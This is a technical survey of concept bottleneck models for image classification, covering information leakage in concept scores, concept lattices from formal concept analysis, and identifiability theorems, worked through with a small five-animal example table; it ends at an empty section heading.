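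Human labels show how much a short list of concepts can miss. *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (Ahammed, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of each CUB species' training pictures had each attribute. The share was zero for 53.9% of the species-attribute pairs, below 5% for another 13.3%, and at least 5% for the remaining third or so. Some of the pairs in that last group are labelling errors, but a list with a few concepts per species would treat the attribute as absent in most of them.

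### Information hidden in the scores

Leakage can also occur when the labels are right. A concept score is usually a graded number, and its exact value can reveal more than whether the concept is present. If a detector gives zebras 0.91 for stripes and tigers 0.97, both scores correctly indicate stripes, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the animals apart.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that this follows from the training objective. The objective requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, the part of the model reserved for one concept could encode the whole picture and still satisfy the objective. Correcting a concept by hand is then risky, because changing the stripes score may also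 change whatever else it encodes.

One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the classifier uses it. Almudévar and colleagues propose a softer version, the minimal concept bottleneck model. It adds a penalty that pulls each score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Zebras and tigers should then get nearly the same score for stripes.

To measure leakage, Alshami and colleagues compare how much a concept's score and its true label each reveal about the class:

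leakage = max(0, [I(score, class) − I(label, class)] / H(class)).

H is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much of that uncertainty the score or label removes. With five equally common animals, H is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A yes/no label for stripes removes 0.97 bits. A score with one value for zebras, another for tigers and a third for the other animals removes 1.37 bits. The leakage is (1.37 − 0.97)/2.32, or about 0.17. Alshami and colleagues found that graded scores leak more than yes/no scores, but that models with yes/no scores are often less accurate and harder to train.

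Both the penalty and the measure depend on the labels. If the rule marks stripes only on zebras, a score that simply detects zebras has no leakage by this formula, because the stripes label reveals just as much about the class. A minimal model would learn that detector without a penalty. These methods can keep extra information out of a concept's score, but they can't show that the concept is named correctly.

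### Can leakage be useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because concept sets are almost never complete. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles from its concepts if scales aren't among them. Adding concepts automatically doesn't fully solve this, because the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. When he trained models on CUB with fewer and fewer concepts, the ones that limited leakage lost the most accuracy.

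He distinguishes leakage about the class from leakage about other concepts, and calls leakage benign if people can still correct the model. He proposes training the model to predict the right class both when it works alone and when a person has set every concept to its true value. The model can then use extra information from the picture without ignoring the corrections. He accepts that leakage may help a model rely on misleading features, but considers this a general problem of neural networks.

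Yan, Feng and colleagues' results with a minimal concept bottleneck model fit the point about incomplete concepts. On CUB, the model reached 61.4%, compared with 84.4% for the linear probe. On FunnyBirds, whose artificial species are combinations of the named parts, it reached 85.5%, compared with 78.8% for the probe. Strict concepts seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, when they fully describe the classes.

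Benign leakage is still a problem, though, for someone who wants to know what distinguishes two classes. If the animal table loses its hooves column, the horse and the lion both have a mane and no stripes, so a model without leakage can't tell them apart. A leaky model can, but its explanation for both answers is the same two concepts. It is more accurate, and people may still be able to correct it, but its concepts no longer explain how the classes differ.

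### Labelling pictures from every class

De Santis and colleagues designed M-CBM, a model that doesn't restrict concepts to particular classes. They train a sparse autoencoder on an existing classifier's activations, and GPT-4.1 names each entry from ten pictures that activate it and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then checks up to 1,000 pictures for the concept. Half of these activated the entry and half didn't, and both halves come from across the classes. A tiger can therefore count as striped even if nobody listed stripes for tigers.

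The models are compared by how many concepts account for 95% of the total contribution to a class's logit. With an average of five such concepts, M-CBM reached 73.7% accuracy on CUB, compared with 69.1% for VLG-CBM without its class-based rule and 58.1% for LF-CBM. On ImageNet, M-CBM reached 72.2%, about four percentage points below the original network. Its ImageNet weights show which concepts two classes share and which separate them. For example, modems and radios share concepts for ports and antennas, while indicator lights suggest a modem and control knobs suggest a radio.

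M-CBM still leaks. With ten or more contributing concepts, random words did about as well as real ones on CUB, and even with few concepts, random words did far better than chance. GPT-4.1's judgements are also uncertain, since they agreed with CUB's noisy image-level labels only 69% of the time, or 74% when the model received one picture at a time.

EA-CBM instead trains the detector to respond to the right part of the picture. During training, it uses the outlines or positions of the features and rewards high activations inside those areas and low activations outside them. It also blurs the feature in some pictures and another part of the object in others, and learns to lower the concept's score more when the feature is blurred.

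To test this, Yan, Feng and colleagues found the point in each picture that contributed most to a concept's score and drew a 90-by-90-pixel window around it. On CUB, the window touched the right feature 98.4% of the time for EA-CBM and 34.3% for PS-CBM. Without the training on regions, EA-CBM's figure fell to 17.8%, while its accuracy and its precision in predicting concepts hardly changed. Those two measures therefore give little indication of which part of a picture a detector uses. The window test counts near misses as hits, and a detector that uses the right part of the picture may still not detect the right concept. A detector for "black beak" could use the beak's shape to recognise the species, rather than detect the beak's colour.

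## Ordering concepts by the classes that share them (concept lattices)

PS-CBM assigns each concept to a set of classes, and these sets often overlap. In the five-animal table, every animal with hooves also has a mane, but the lion has a mane and no hooves, so "mane" is the more general concept. Formal concept analysis is a branch of mathematics for finding all such relations in a table. It began in 1982 with an article by Rudolf Wille, reprinted as *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (Wille, 2009).

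### Formal concepts

In this field, the features in the columns are called attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of classes with all the attributes they share, provided no other class has all of those attributes. In symbols, let A↑ be the set of attributes that every class in A has, and let B↓ be the set of classes that have every attribute in B. The pair (A, B) is a formal concept if A↑ = B and B↓ = A.

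One way to find a formal concept is to start with a single attribute, such as hooves. The animals with hooves are the zebra and the horse. Both also have a mane, so the formal concept pairs the zebra and horse with hooves and a mane. The animal table has five formal concepts.

| Classes | Attributes they all share |
|---|---|
| All five | None |
| Zebra, horse, lion | Mane |
| Zebra, tiger | Stripes |
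| Zebra, horse | Hooves, mane |
| Zebra | Stripes, hooves, mane |

Formal concepts are ordered in a concept lattice, where one concept lies above another if it contains all of the other's classes and more. Each step down leads to a concept with fewer classes and more attributes. The concept containing only the zebra lies below both "zebra, tiger" and "zebra, horse". A tree couldn't show this because each category in it has only one parent.

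*Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) points out that the construction has no settings, so each table has exactly one lattice. Errors in the table therefore change the lattice. If someone filled in the lion's row from a photograph of a lioness, the formal concept for "mane" alone would disappear, because only the zebra and the horse would still have a mane.

### Classes that stand alone

Only the zebra has a formal concept that includes no other animal. The tiger's one attribute is stripes, which the zebra also has, so every formal concept that includes the tiger also includes the zebra. The same is true of the horse and the lion. The cougar has no attributes, so it appears only in the formal concept that includes all five animals.

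A class stands alone in the lattice if no other class has all of its attributes. This is stricter than having a unique signature, because the lattice records only the attributes a class has.

A classifier that only adds up scores for the concepts that are present has the same limitation. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that computes each class's logit by adding the scores of that class's concepts. With perfect detectors, a picture of a tiger would give both tiger and zebra a logit of 1. Sun and colleagues accept such ties, because a model could break them only by using information beyond the concepts.

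Pan (2026), in *Formal Concept Analysis with Three Types of Negation*, notes that the classical theory has no mechanism for negation. One remedy is to treat absences as attributes too, as *Optimization in Engine Design via Formal Concept Analysis using Negative Attributes* (2016) does for engine faults. Adding columns for "no stripes", "no hooves" and "no mane" to the animal table raises the number of formal concepts from five to 15, and each animal then has a concept that contains no other animal. Pan also distinguishes the absence of an attribute from its opposite and from states in between. For example, night is the opposite of day, and dusk is between the two.

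In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) included absences in tables built from trained networks. In these tables, a class has a neuron of the last hidden layer if the weight from that neuron to the class's logit is positive, and lacks it otherwise. They trained networks with 16 such neurons to recognise 131 kinds of fruit and vegetable. Including absences increased the number of formal concepts in the lattices from 5,200–6,573 to 126,487–134,100.

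Sixteen neurons allow 65,536 different rows, but one network had the same row for a type of cherry and a plum, and another had the same row for two varieties of apple. Both networks were still about 98% accurate because they use the exact weights, not just the signs.

Hirth and Hanika found the opposite problem in networks trained on ImageNet. Every class had a different row, but the rows were often useless for recognising pictures. They reduced each of a picture's activations to yes or no and chose the class with the nearest row. In six networks for which they report results, that class matched the network's answer for between 0% and 96% of the pictures. The method worked worst in networks whose activations are never negative, where a threshold of zero is a poor test of absence.

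### Matching lattice levels to network layers

*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) uses a lattice to train a concept bottleneck model called FoCA-CBM. Most bottleneck models compute all their concepts in one layer, just before they predict the class. FoCA-CBM computes general attributes in an earlier part of the network and more specific ones later.

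FoCA-CBM needs a finished class-concept table before training starts, so it doesn't discover the attributes itself. For AwA2, the second version of Animals with Attributes, human experts made the table. For CIFAR100 and ImageNet100, which have 100 classes each, the language model GPT-3 listed each class's features, and a program then reduced the lists to 700 attributes per dataset. Some attributes describe the surroundings, such as "a zoo" and "a heat lamp" for the Komodo dragon. Others are wrong. For example, the electric ray is marked as both a fish and a mammal.

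| Dataset | Classes | Attributes | Share of 1s in the table | Formal concepts | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 50 | 85 | 37% | 64,315 | 26 |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 700 | 2.3% | 915 | 10 |
| ImageNet100 | 100 | 700 | 2.6% | 1,593 | 10 |

AwA2 has the fewest attributes but by far the most formal concepts, because an average animal has 31 of the 85 attributes and animals share them in many combinations. In all three lattices, the bottom formal concept contains no class, and the level above it has exactly one formal concept per class. Each class's attributes are therefore enough to identify it, at least in the table.

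The program matches lattice levels to the network's blocks, which are groups of layers, by counting classes. It clusters the training pictures by their activations at the end of a block, using as many clusters as there are classes. With n clusters, the average number of classes per cluster is

D = (1/n) Σₖ (number of different classes in cluster k).

For each lattice level, the program also computes the average number of classes per formal concept. It assigns the level to the earliest block where D is no larger than this average.

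In the animal lattice, a formal concept's level can be the length of the longest path up to it from the bottom. Formal concepts then average three classes at the level with "mane" alone, two at the level with "zebra, tiger" and "zebra, horse", and one at the zebra's level. If D is 2.8, 1.7 and 1.0 in three successive blocks, the blocks get these levels in that order.

This count ignores which classes are in a cluster, so it can match a block that groups tigers with cougars to a level that groups tigers with zebras. A single stray picture also adds a whole class to the count.

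The main results use only two levels per dataset, even for AwA2, which has 26. In the best ImageNet100 model, the fifth level above the bottom guides the third of four blocks, and the level of single classes guides the last block. Replacing the fifth level with the third level lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.3%. The best CIFAR100 model uses the second level, and replacing it with the fifth lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 73.9%.

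### Narrowing down the classes

At each chosen block, the model predicts the level's attributes and uses their scores to predict which classes are still possible. Whiskers and fur might rule out tortoises and whales, leaving cats, dogs, lions and tigers. "Domesticated" would then leave cats and dogs. During training, the correct group for a picture is every class that shares a formal concept with the true class at that level.

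The model passes this narrowing on by multiplying each class's score by a number between 0 and 1 from the earlier classifier:

new score = s₂ × σ(s₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here s₁ is the class's earlier score and s₂ its later one. If "whale" scores −3 at the earlier block, σ(s₁) is about 0.05, and a later score of 4 shrinks to about 0.2. The multiplication moves the score towards 0 but doesn't make it strongly negative, so it weakens a class without excluding it. Without this step, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet100, 2.5 on CIFAR100 and 0.4 on AwA2.

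Vemuri and colleagues also present a proof that FoCA-CBM is much less likely to readmit a class it has ruled out than a model trained on random groups. The proof assumes that each picture's correct groups are nested, with the group at each more specific level lying inside the one before. This isn't true of every lattice if levels are measured by the longest path from the bottom, as theirs appear to be. In the animal lattice, no formal concept at the level with "mane" contains the tiger, so the tiger's group there is empty, but one level down its group is zebra and tiger. It is unclear how often this happens in larger lattices.

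Giving FoCA-CBM the wrong group half the time lowered its accuracy on ImageNet100 from 91.4% to 29.0%. Training it on class labels alone, without attribute or group labels, lowered accuracy about as much, to 29.2%. An ordinary bottleneck model, which has no groups, reached 88.3%. FoCA-CBM's narrowing step therefore needs correct groups, but a classifier can be accurate without the lattice's order.

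### Accuracy and cluster quality

Vemuri and colleagues compared FoCA-CBM with ten other concept-based models. The table shows four of those models and a "stacked" version of FoCA-CBM, which places the attribute layers one after another behind the network instead of connecting them to its blocks. Impurity is the degree to which the clusters mix classes, averaged over the network's blocks. A cluster of one class scores 0, and a cluster that is half zebras and half horses scores 0.5.

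| Model | ImageNet100 accuracy | AwA2 accuracy | CIFAR100 accuracy | ImageNet100 impurity | AwA2 impurity | CIFAR100 impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 88.3% | 90.4% | 76.6% | 0.662 | 0.628 | 0.712 |
| Concept embedding model | 86.5% | 93.1% | 77.3% | 0.678 | 0.646 | 0.811 |
| Stochastic CBM | 86.0% | 90.4% | 79.1% | 0.662 | 0.615 | 0.705 |
| HybridCBM | 79.5% | 92.3% | 59.5% | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.907 |
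| FoCA-CBM, stacked | 88.4% | 88.3% | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.688 |
| FoCA-CBM | 91.9% | 92.1% | 79.5% | 0.573 | 0.571 | 0.622 |

FoCA-CBM is clearly the most accurate on ImageNet100, but the concept embedding model and HybridCBM are more accurate on AwA2. The concept embedding model uses several numbers per concept, which leaves more room for leakage. In tests on other data, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that this model leaked about twice as much class information per concept as an ordinary bottleneck model.

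On CIFAR100, FoCA-CBM's lead over the stochastic model is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the stacked version of FoCA-CBM is almost three points better than FoCA-CBM itself. The lattice's attribute sets may help on that dataset, but training an earlier block on some of them does not. Built on a transformer, FoCA-CBM reached 86.7% on CIFAR100, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary bottleneck model.

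FoCA-CBM has the lowest impurity on all three datasets, and its clusters also score best on a measure of compactness and separation. Four of the ten other models, including HybridCBM and LaBo, have the same cluster scores as each other on each dataset, apparently because they all leave the same pretrained network unchanged. Comparing FoCA-CBM with the models that retrain the network is fairer, and it scores better than those too. This is partly because it is trained to separate groups of classes in an earlier block and the others aren't. Purer clusters show that a block separates the classes better, but they don't show that it detects the named attributes.

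### Correcting attributes at an earlier layer

With two attribute layers, people can correct a mistake in either one. If the model mistakes an elephant for a dog, a general attribute is probably wrong, while mistaking a cat for a dog more likely comes from an error in a specific attribute.

Vemuri and colleagues tested this on four random sets of misclassified ImageNet100 pictures, making 20 attribute corrections per picture. They chose which layer to correct according to where the model had dropped the right class from its candidates. In all four sets, this fixed more predictions than making all the corrections in the last layer. Attribute scores in earlier layers don't feed into those in later layers, so correcting the earlier scores helps only by changing how strongly each class is carried forward.

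Choosing the layer this way requires knowing the right class, which a person checking an unfamiliar picture may not know. In a separate experiment on all the test pictures, correcting general attributes also raised accuracy the most per correction.

### Leakage or redundancy

This design also works with a hierarchy made by GPT-4. Vemuri and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the attributes into a general set and a specific set, and group the classes. The resulting model was slightly less accurate than the lattice version on ImageNet100 and slightly more accurate on the other two datasets.

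They argue that the lattice is still better because it reduces leakage. To test this, they switched off a random 1% of the attributes in each model. They interpret a small drop in accuracy as a sign of leakage.

| Source of the hierarchy | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept lattice | 91.9% → 60.6% | 92.1% → 91.5% | 79.5% → 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | 91.5% → 89.2% | 92.7% → 92.3% | 80.4% → 76.2% |

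The test can show very little on AwA2, because 1% of its 85 attributes is less than one. On the other two datasets, 1% is seven of 700 attributes.

Sun and colleagues had used a similar test, but removed the most important concepts first. They compared the results with those of a model whose concepts were random. On a dataset of flowers, that model was still about 90% accurate after losing the most important 10% of its concepts. A model can therefore stay accurate after losing many concepts even if they are meaningless, though this can also happen with meaningful concepts that are redundant.

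The animal tables show why. With the three-column table, a model that detects every attribute perfectly and picks the nearest row falls from 100% to 60% accuracy when stripes is switched off. With the six-column table, designed to correct one error, switching off any single column leaves accuracy at 100%. Neither model leaks, but if a leaky model's "stripes" detector has actually learned "zebra or tiger", switching it off in the three-column table also lowers accuracy to 60%.

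A better test would compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy possible from the correct attribute labels after the same removal. Two ImageNet100 classes with 18 attributes each, six of them shared, differ in 24 columns, so removing seven still leaves their rows different. A model without leakage could therefore lose very little accuracy, so the GPT-4 model's small drop isn't evidence of leakage.

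The lattice model's large drop is harder to explain. An ImageNet100 class has about 18 of the 700 attributes, so when seven are switched off at random, about five classes in six lose none of theirs. If the model relied only on the attributes each class has, most classes should be unaffected, yet accuracy fell by 31 points. One possible reason is that the classifier receives raw scores, where 0 means "undecided" and an absent attribute should have a negative score. If switching off an attribute sets its score to 0, this would also change the classifier's input for pictures that lack the attribute.

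Other tests of leakage use the correct labels directly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow. This test can't detect leakage here, because every class has a unique row and so the true concepts already allow 100% accuracy.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that would still work. The test keeps only the concepts least related to the class, then trains one classifier on their true labels and another on the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the class better, they leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the pictures. The labels then no longer describe the pictures, so accuracy well above chance would be a sign of leakage.

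FoCA-CBM's training results also give some reason to suspect leakage. Training the attribute detectors and classifiers together gave 91.9% accuracy on ImageNet100, while training them independently gave 77.5%. Vemuri and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that build up between layers and to the narrowing step, which needs feedback from the class labels. Leakage could also contribute, because joint training lets the attribute scores carry any information that helps predict the class.

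Giving the attribute labels 100 times more weight during training raised attribute accuracy from 88.5% to 95.2%, but lowered class accuracy to about 88%. If attribute accuracy covers all 700 attributes, both attribute accuracies are below the 97.4% that a detector would get by marking every attribute as absent.

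## When comparing classes can isolate a shared concept (an identifiability theorem)

Every animal with hooves in the five-animal table also has a mane. A detector that responds to either manes or hooves therefore responds to the same three animals (zebras, horses and lions) as a detector for manes alone. Someone who knows only which classes a detector responds to can't tell the two apart. Concept vectors have the same weakness when a concept coincides with a group of classes.

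In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, comparing classes rules out such mixtures, even for concepts that several classes share. Their theorem applies to any method that reproduces the distribution of pictures in each class, given unlimited data, and that keeps the number of 1s in its class-concept table low.

### What identifiability means

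*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its parameters. If two identifiable models produce the same distribution, they must have the same parameters.

Pictures alone usually aren't enough to identify the concepts behind them. Suppose two numbers, s for stripes and h for hooves, determine everything in a picture. As with the "pizza" and "violin" scores in the random-phrase example, the sum a = s + h and the difference b = s − h contain the same information, so a program that starts from a and b can draw the same pictures. The pictures give no reason to prefer s and h, although only s and h match what a person sees. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that the concepts can't in general be recovered from the pictures if the function that turns concepts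 into pictures can be any nonlinear function, even when the concepts are statistically independent.

Even with identifiability, a method can at best recover the concepts in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. The score for stripes might therefore fall as the stripes get stronger, and someone still has to name the concept. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that matching learned concepts to human labels afterwards works only if the method has recovered them this well. For example, relabelling the outputs corrects a model that has only shuffled handwritten digits, such as by always calling a 4 an 8, but it can't separate two digits that the model gives the same output.

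### How the theorem models pictures

Zheng and colleagues assume that an unknown function f turns a list of concepts z into a picture x:

x = f(z), with z = (z_A, z_B) and z_A = g(c, θ).

The class labels c affect the concepts in z_A, such as stripes, through another unknown function g. Everything else that affects these concepts, including chance, is represented by θ. The concepts in z_B, such as lighting, vary in the same way in every class. The matrix M has a row for each concept and a column for each class, with a 1 wherever the class affects the concept. It is the transpose of the class-concept table used here.

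"Nonparametric" in the paper's title means that f and g need not follow any particular formula, though they must meet some conditions. The function f must be smooth and reversible, so that different concepts always produce different pictures. Photographs often violate reversibility. If tall grass covers a horse's feet, the picture looks the same whatever is under the grass.

The model also assumes that the concepts in z_A vary independently within a class. For example, wings and feathers go together across animals, but Zheng and colleagues suggest that they vary independently among birds. Lions are a counterexample, since a mane and a heavier build occur together in males. The part of the proof that separates the class-dependent concepts from one another doesn't use this assumption, so such counterexamples matter less.

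That part does need each class's effects on its concepts to vary. For a class with two concepts, the effects might be (1, 2) for one picture and (3, 4) for another. Effects of (1, 2) and (2, 4) wouldn't be enough, because the two concepts would always change in the same proportion. The theorem defines these effects as derivatives with respect to the class label, which treats the label as a quantity that can change gradually, although a picture either shows a zebra or doesn't. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) proves closely related results, with separate theorems for continuous and discrete variables.

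### Why mixtures add 1s to the table

The theorem also requires the learned table to have no more 1s than the true one, which rules out most mixtures. A score that mixes two concepts depends on every class that has either concept, unless the effects cancel, so replacing a concept with a mixture tends to add 1s. The five-animal table has seven 1s. The last column below adds a cow, which has hooves but no stripes or mane.

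| Learned concepts | 1s for five animals | 1s with the cow |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, hooves, mane | 7 | 8 |
| Stripes mixed with hooves; hooves; mane | 8 | 10 |
| Stripes mixed with mane; hooves; mane | 9 | 10 |
| Stripes; hooves mixed with stripes; mane | 8 | 9 |
| Stripes; hooves mixed with mane; mane | 8 | 9 |
| Stripes; hooves; mane mixed with stripes | 8 | 9 |
| Stripes; hooves; mane mixed with hooves | 7 | 9 |

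With five animals, a method that selects for fewer 1s rejects every mixture in the table except the mane mixed with hooves. That mixture adds no 1s because zebras and horses already have a 1 for mane. Including the cow, which has a 0 for mane, gives this mixture an extra 1 too.

The proof generalises this count. Let ẑ be the learned scores and T the matrix of derivatives ∂ẑ/∂z, which shows the true concepts each learned score depends on. By the chain rule, a class's effects on the learned scores equal T times its effects on the true concepts. Those effects vary enough that they can't cancel everywhere, so a class that affects a concept also affects every learned score that depends on it. T is invertible, so each true concept can be paired with a different learned score that depends on it. After reordering the concepts, the learned table therefore contains every 1 in the true table. It has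 no more 1s than the true table, so the two are the same. The learned mane score can then depend on hooves only if every class with hooves has a mane.

### Comparing two classes or several

The simplest result compares two classes. If Aᵢ is the set of concepts that class i has, and Aᵢ∖Aⱼ the set that i has and j lacks, then

∂ẑ_π(Aᵢ∖Aⱼ) / ∂z_Aⱼ = 0,

where π matches the learned scores to the true concepts. In other words, the learned scores for what class i has and class j lacks don't respond to any of class j's concepts.

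Tigers have stripes and horses don't, so the learned stripes score can't depend on hooves or manes, which horses have. This single comparison isolates stripes, even though tigers share them with zebras. Comparing zebras with tigers is less informative because it separates hooves and manes from stripes but not from each other. Comparing lions with cougars gives no information about manes, because cougars have none of the concepts in the table.

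Zheng and colleagues extend the result to any set of classes. If only one class in the set has a concept, the learned score for that concept doesn't depend on any concept of the other classes. Among horses, tigers and lions, for example, only horses have hooves, while tigers have stripes and lions have manes. Comparing all three isolates hooves, which isn't possible by comparing any two of the five animals.

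These local results are useful when some concepts can't be isolated, because the guarantee still holds for the others. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with theories that give no guarantee if any of their general assumptions fails.

### Structural diversity

Isolating every class-dependent concept requires a suitable group of classes to compare for each one. Zheng and colleagues call this condition structural diversity. For each concept i, there must be a group J of at least two classes in which exactly one class, j, has the concept. Concept i must also be the only concept that all the other classes in J lack. In terms of M, Mᵢⱼ is 1, Mᵢₖ is 0 for every other class k in J, and no other row of M contains only 0s for those other classes.

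| Concept | Class with the concept | Other classes in the group | Concepts the others have between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Tiger | Horse | Hooves, mane | Passes |
| Hooves | Horse | Tiger, lion | Stripes, mane | Passes |
| Mane | Lion | Tiger, cougar | Stripes | Fails |
| Mane, after adding the cow | Lion | Tiger, cow | Stripes, hooves | Passes |

The mane fails in the original table because tigers and cougars are the only animals without one, and neither has hooves. With the cow included, all three concepts pass.

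Equivalently, the mane passes if every other concept occurs in at least one class without a mane. All the concepts pass if no concept's set of classes is contained in another's. Lachapelle and colleagues reach the same condition for a problem with actions instead of classes. In one of their examples, pictures show a tree, a robot and a ball, and an action turns the robot's wheels. If an action directly affects only the robot, their theorem guarantees that one learned score tracks only the robot's position.

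Structural diversity can hold even when classes have many concepts in common. Suppose five animals each lack a different one of five concepts. Each concept then belongs to four animals, but all five concepts satisfy the condition because, for each concept, one animal lacks only that concept.

An exclusive concept, however, can make its class's other concepts harder to isolate. If the table had a column for a striped mane, which only zebras have, that concept would pass, but stripes, hooves and mane would all fail. The only class with a striped mane also has those three concepts, so the learned score for any of the three could respond to the striped mane.

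The condition is also hard to meet with few classes. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their notation with sharks, which have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles, which have "ocean" and "shell". Only "shell" meets the condition. Comparing the two classes can't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither.

When structural diversity and the other assumptions hold, the main theorem gives

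ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)) for each class-dependent concept, and ẑ_B = h(z_B).

Each hᵢ is a reversible change of scale, so each learned score depends on exactly one concept. The theorem also separates the class-independent concepts from the class-dependent ones, but it may leave the class-independent concepts mixed with one another. This separation requires that any group of pictures that can't be defined by class-independent concepts alone have different probabilities in at least two classes. Zheng and colleagues consider this likely for real classes, since it fails only if some such group is equally common in every class.

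They also give a condition for separating the class-independent concepts from one another. Each concept must have a set of pixels that it influences, and no other class-independent concept can influence every pixel in that set. A concept like lighting could prevent this, because if it changes every pixel, no other class-independent concept has such a set.

### Identifiable concepts and unique signatures

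Giving every class a unique signature is neither necessary nor sufficient for a table to meet the conditions for identifiable concepts. The table below adds a cow, a leopard or both to the original five animals. A leopard has no stripes, hooves or mane, so its row is the same as the cougar's.

| Animals | Every signature is unique | Every concept passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original five | Yes | No |
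| Five and cow | Yes | Yes |
| Five and leopard | No | No |
| Five, cow and leopard | No | Yes |

With all seven animals, the theorem allows a method to isolate stripes, hooves and manes, but those three concepts don't distinguish a cougar from a leopard. The original five animals each have a different combination of these concepts, but the learned mane score may respond to hooves.

Signatures are rows and structural diversity compares columns, so adding classes or concepts affects the two properties differently. A new class may duplicate an existing row, but it can't make an existing concept fail structural diversity. Rows that already differ stay different when a concept is added, though the new concept may cause other concepts to fail, as the striped mane does. Researchers who lengthen a list of concepts to tell more classes apart may therefore make the individual concepts harder to isolate.

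Zheng and colleagues also prove that, even without structural diversity, a method can recover the class-concept table up to the order of the concepts. In the original five-animal table, it would correctly assign the mane column to zebras, horses and lions even if the column's score responded partly to hooves. Correct signatures therefore don't prove that each score measures a single concept.

### Sufficient but perhaps not necessary

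It may still be possible to isolate a concept that fails the condition. In the original five-animal table, Zheng and colleagues' proof allows the learned mane score to depend on hooves, but not the learned hooves score to depend on manes. Lachapelle and colleagues' proof allows only the second dependence. A model that met the assumptions of both proofs would therefore isolate the mane without adding a cow to the table.

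The difference comes from independence within a class, which Lachapelle and colleagues do assume. If the mane score also responded to hooves, the mane and hoof scores would tend to rise and fall together across zebra pictures, violating that assumption.

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study data without class labels by comparing which hidden variables influence which parts of the data. They conjecture that a broader form of structural diversity is necessary when nothing restricts the variables' distribution or the function that produces the data. The mane example doesn't contradict this, because independence within a class restricts the distribution.

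The condition on the table can be met with few classes. Four classes are enough for six concepts if each concept belongs to a different pair of classes, since no pair contains another. Zheng and colleagues note that a standard alternative requires 2n + 1 classes for n class-dependent concepts. That alternative would require 13 classes for these six concepts and 171 for the 85 attributes of Animals with Attributes, a dataset with only 50 classes.

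### Tests with known concepts

To test the theorem, Zheng and colleagues generated artificial data from known concepts and trained a model to recover them. They measured success by the mean correlation coefficient, which is computed by matching each learned score to a different true concept and averaging the strength of the correlations. A value of 1 means perfect recovery. Each dataset had 10,000 examples. One experiment used three to six class-dependent concepts, and another used four to ten concepts of both types.

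Over ten trials, the correlations were higher and varied less when Zheng and colleagues generated data that met all the theorem's conditions than when they left out the structural ones. This suggests that the structure of the data matters, as the theorem predicts. But the experiments used far fewer concepts than a dataset like CUB has, and the class-dependent concepts came from simple bell-shaped distributions.

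The theorem assumes that the learned table has no more 1s than the true one, but in practice nobody knows the true number. Zheng and colleagues instead penalized the table's entries and chose the penalty's strength from three values, using the average correlation with the true concepts. This method wouldn't work with photographs, because the true concepts aren't available. In their 2021 paper, Lachapelle and colleagues chose the penalty with a procedure that doesn't need the true concepts.

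### Tests with pictures

Zheng and colleagues also trained models on five image datasets. They changed one learned score at a time and looked at how the generated pictures changed, focusing on the scores that varied most.

| Dataset | Concepts the researchers saw |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width of a pullover; heel height, ankle width and toe width of a boot |
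| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | Angle, height and thickness |
| AnimalFace | "Ursid" (bear-like) and "monochrome" for a panda |
| Flower102 | Blooming, from several angles and in several surroundings |
| FFHQ (human faces) | Mixtures related to age, makeup and gender |

The pictures show that a model can learn scores whose effects people can describe, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. The datasets don't include true values for these concepts, and the researchers chose the names after seeing the pictures. A score that lengthened a pullover's sleeves and slightly widened its shoulders might still look like "sleeve length". Many of the concepts also don't distinguish classes. Any digit can be slanted or thick, so the EMNIST results barely test whether comparing digits isolates a concept that only some of them share.

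The same is true of two other datasets, CUB and the second version of Animals with Attributes. The concepts shown were colour, orientation and size for CUB, and number of animals, orientation and size for Animals with Attributes. Of these, at least orientation depends more on the photograph than on the species. Both datasets have class-concept tables, so researchers could check which attributes satisfy structural diversity and then test whether a model isolates those attributes better than the others.

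Zheng and colleagues also report two measures of how well learned scores separate concepts, a mutual information gap of 8.135 and a DCI score of 16.533, and describe the results as strong. Both measures normally run from 0 to 1, so the figures are presumably percentages, which would make them low.

On FFHQ, changing the score for age altered the skin, eyes and face shape together, and changing the score for makeup altered lipstick, eye shadow and powder. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a case where the theorem can separate a group of concepts but not its members. That may be right, but poor training could produce the same mixtures. A stronger test would use a known table to predict which concepts should mix, then check whether those are the ones that do. Lachapelle and colleagues developed a measure for comparing mixtures with such predictions and used it on artificial data.

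### Other routes to identifiability

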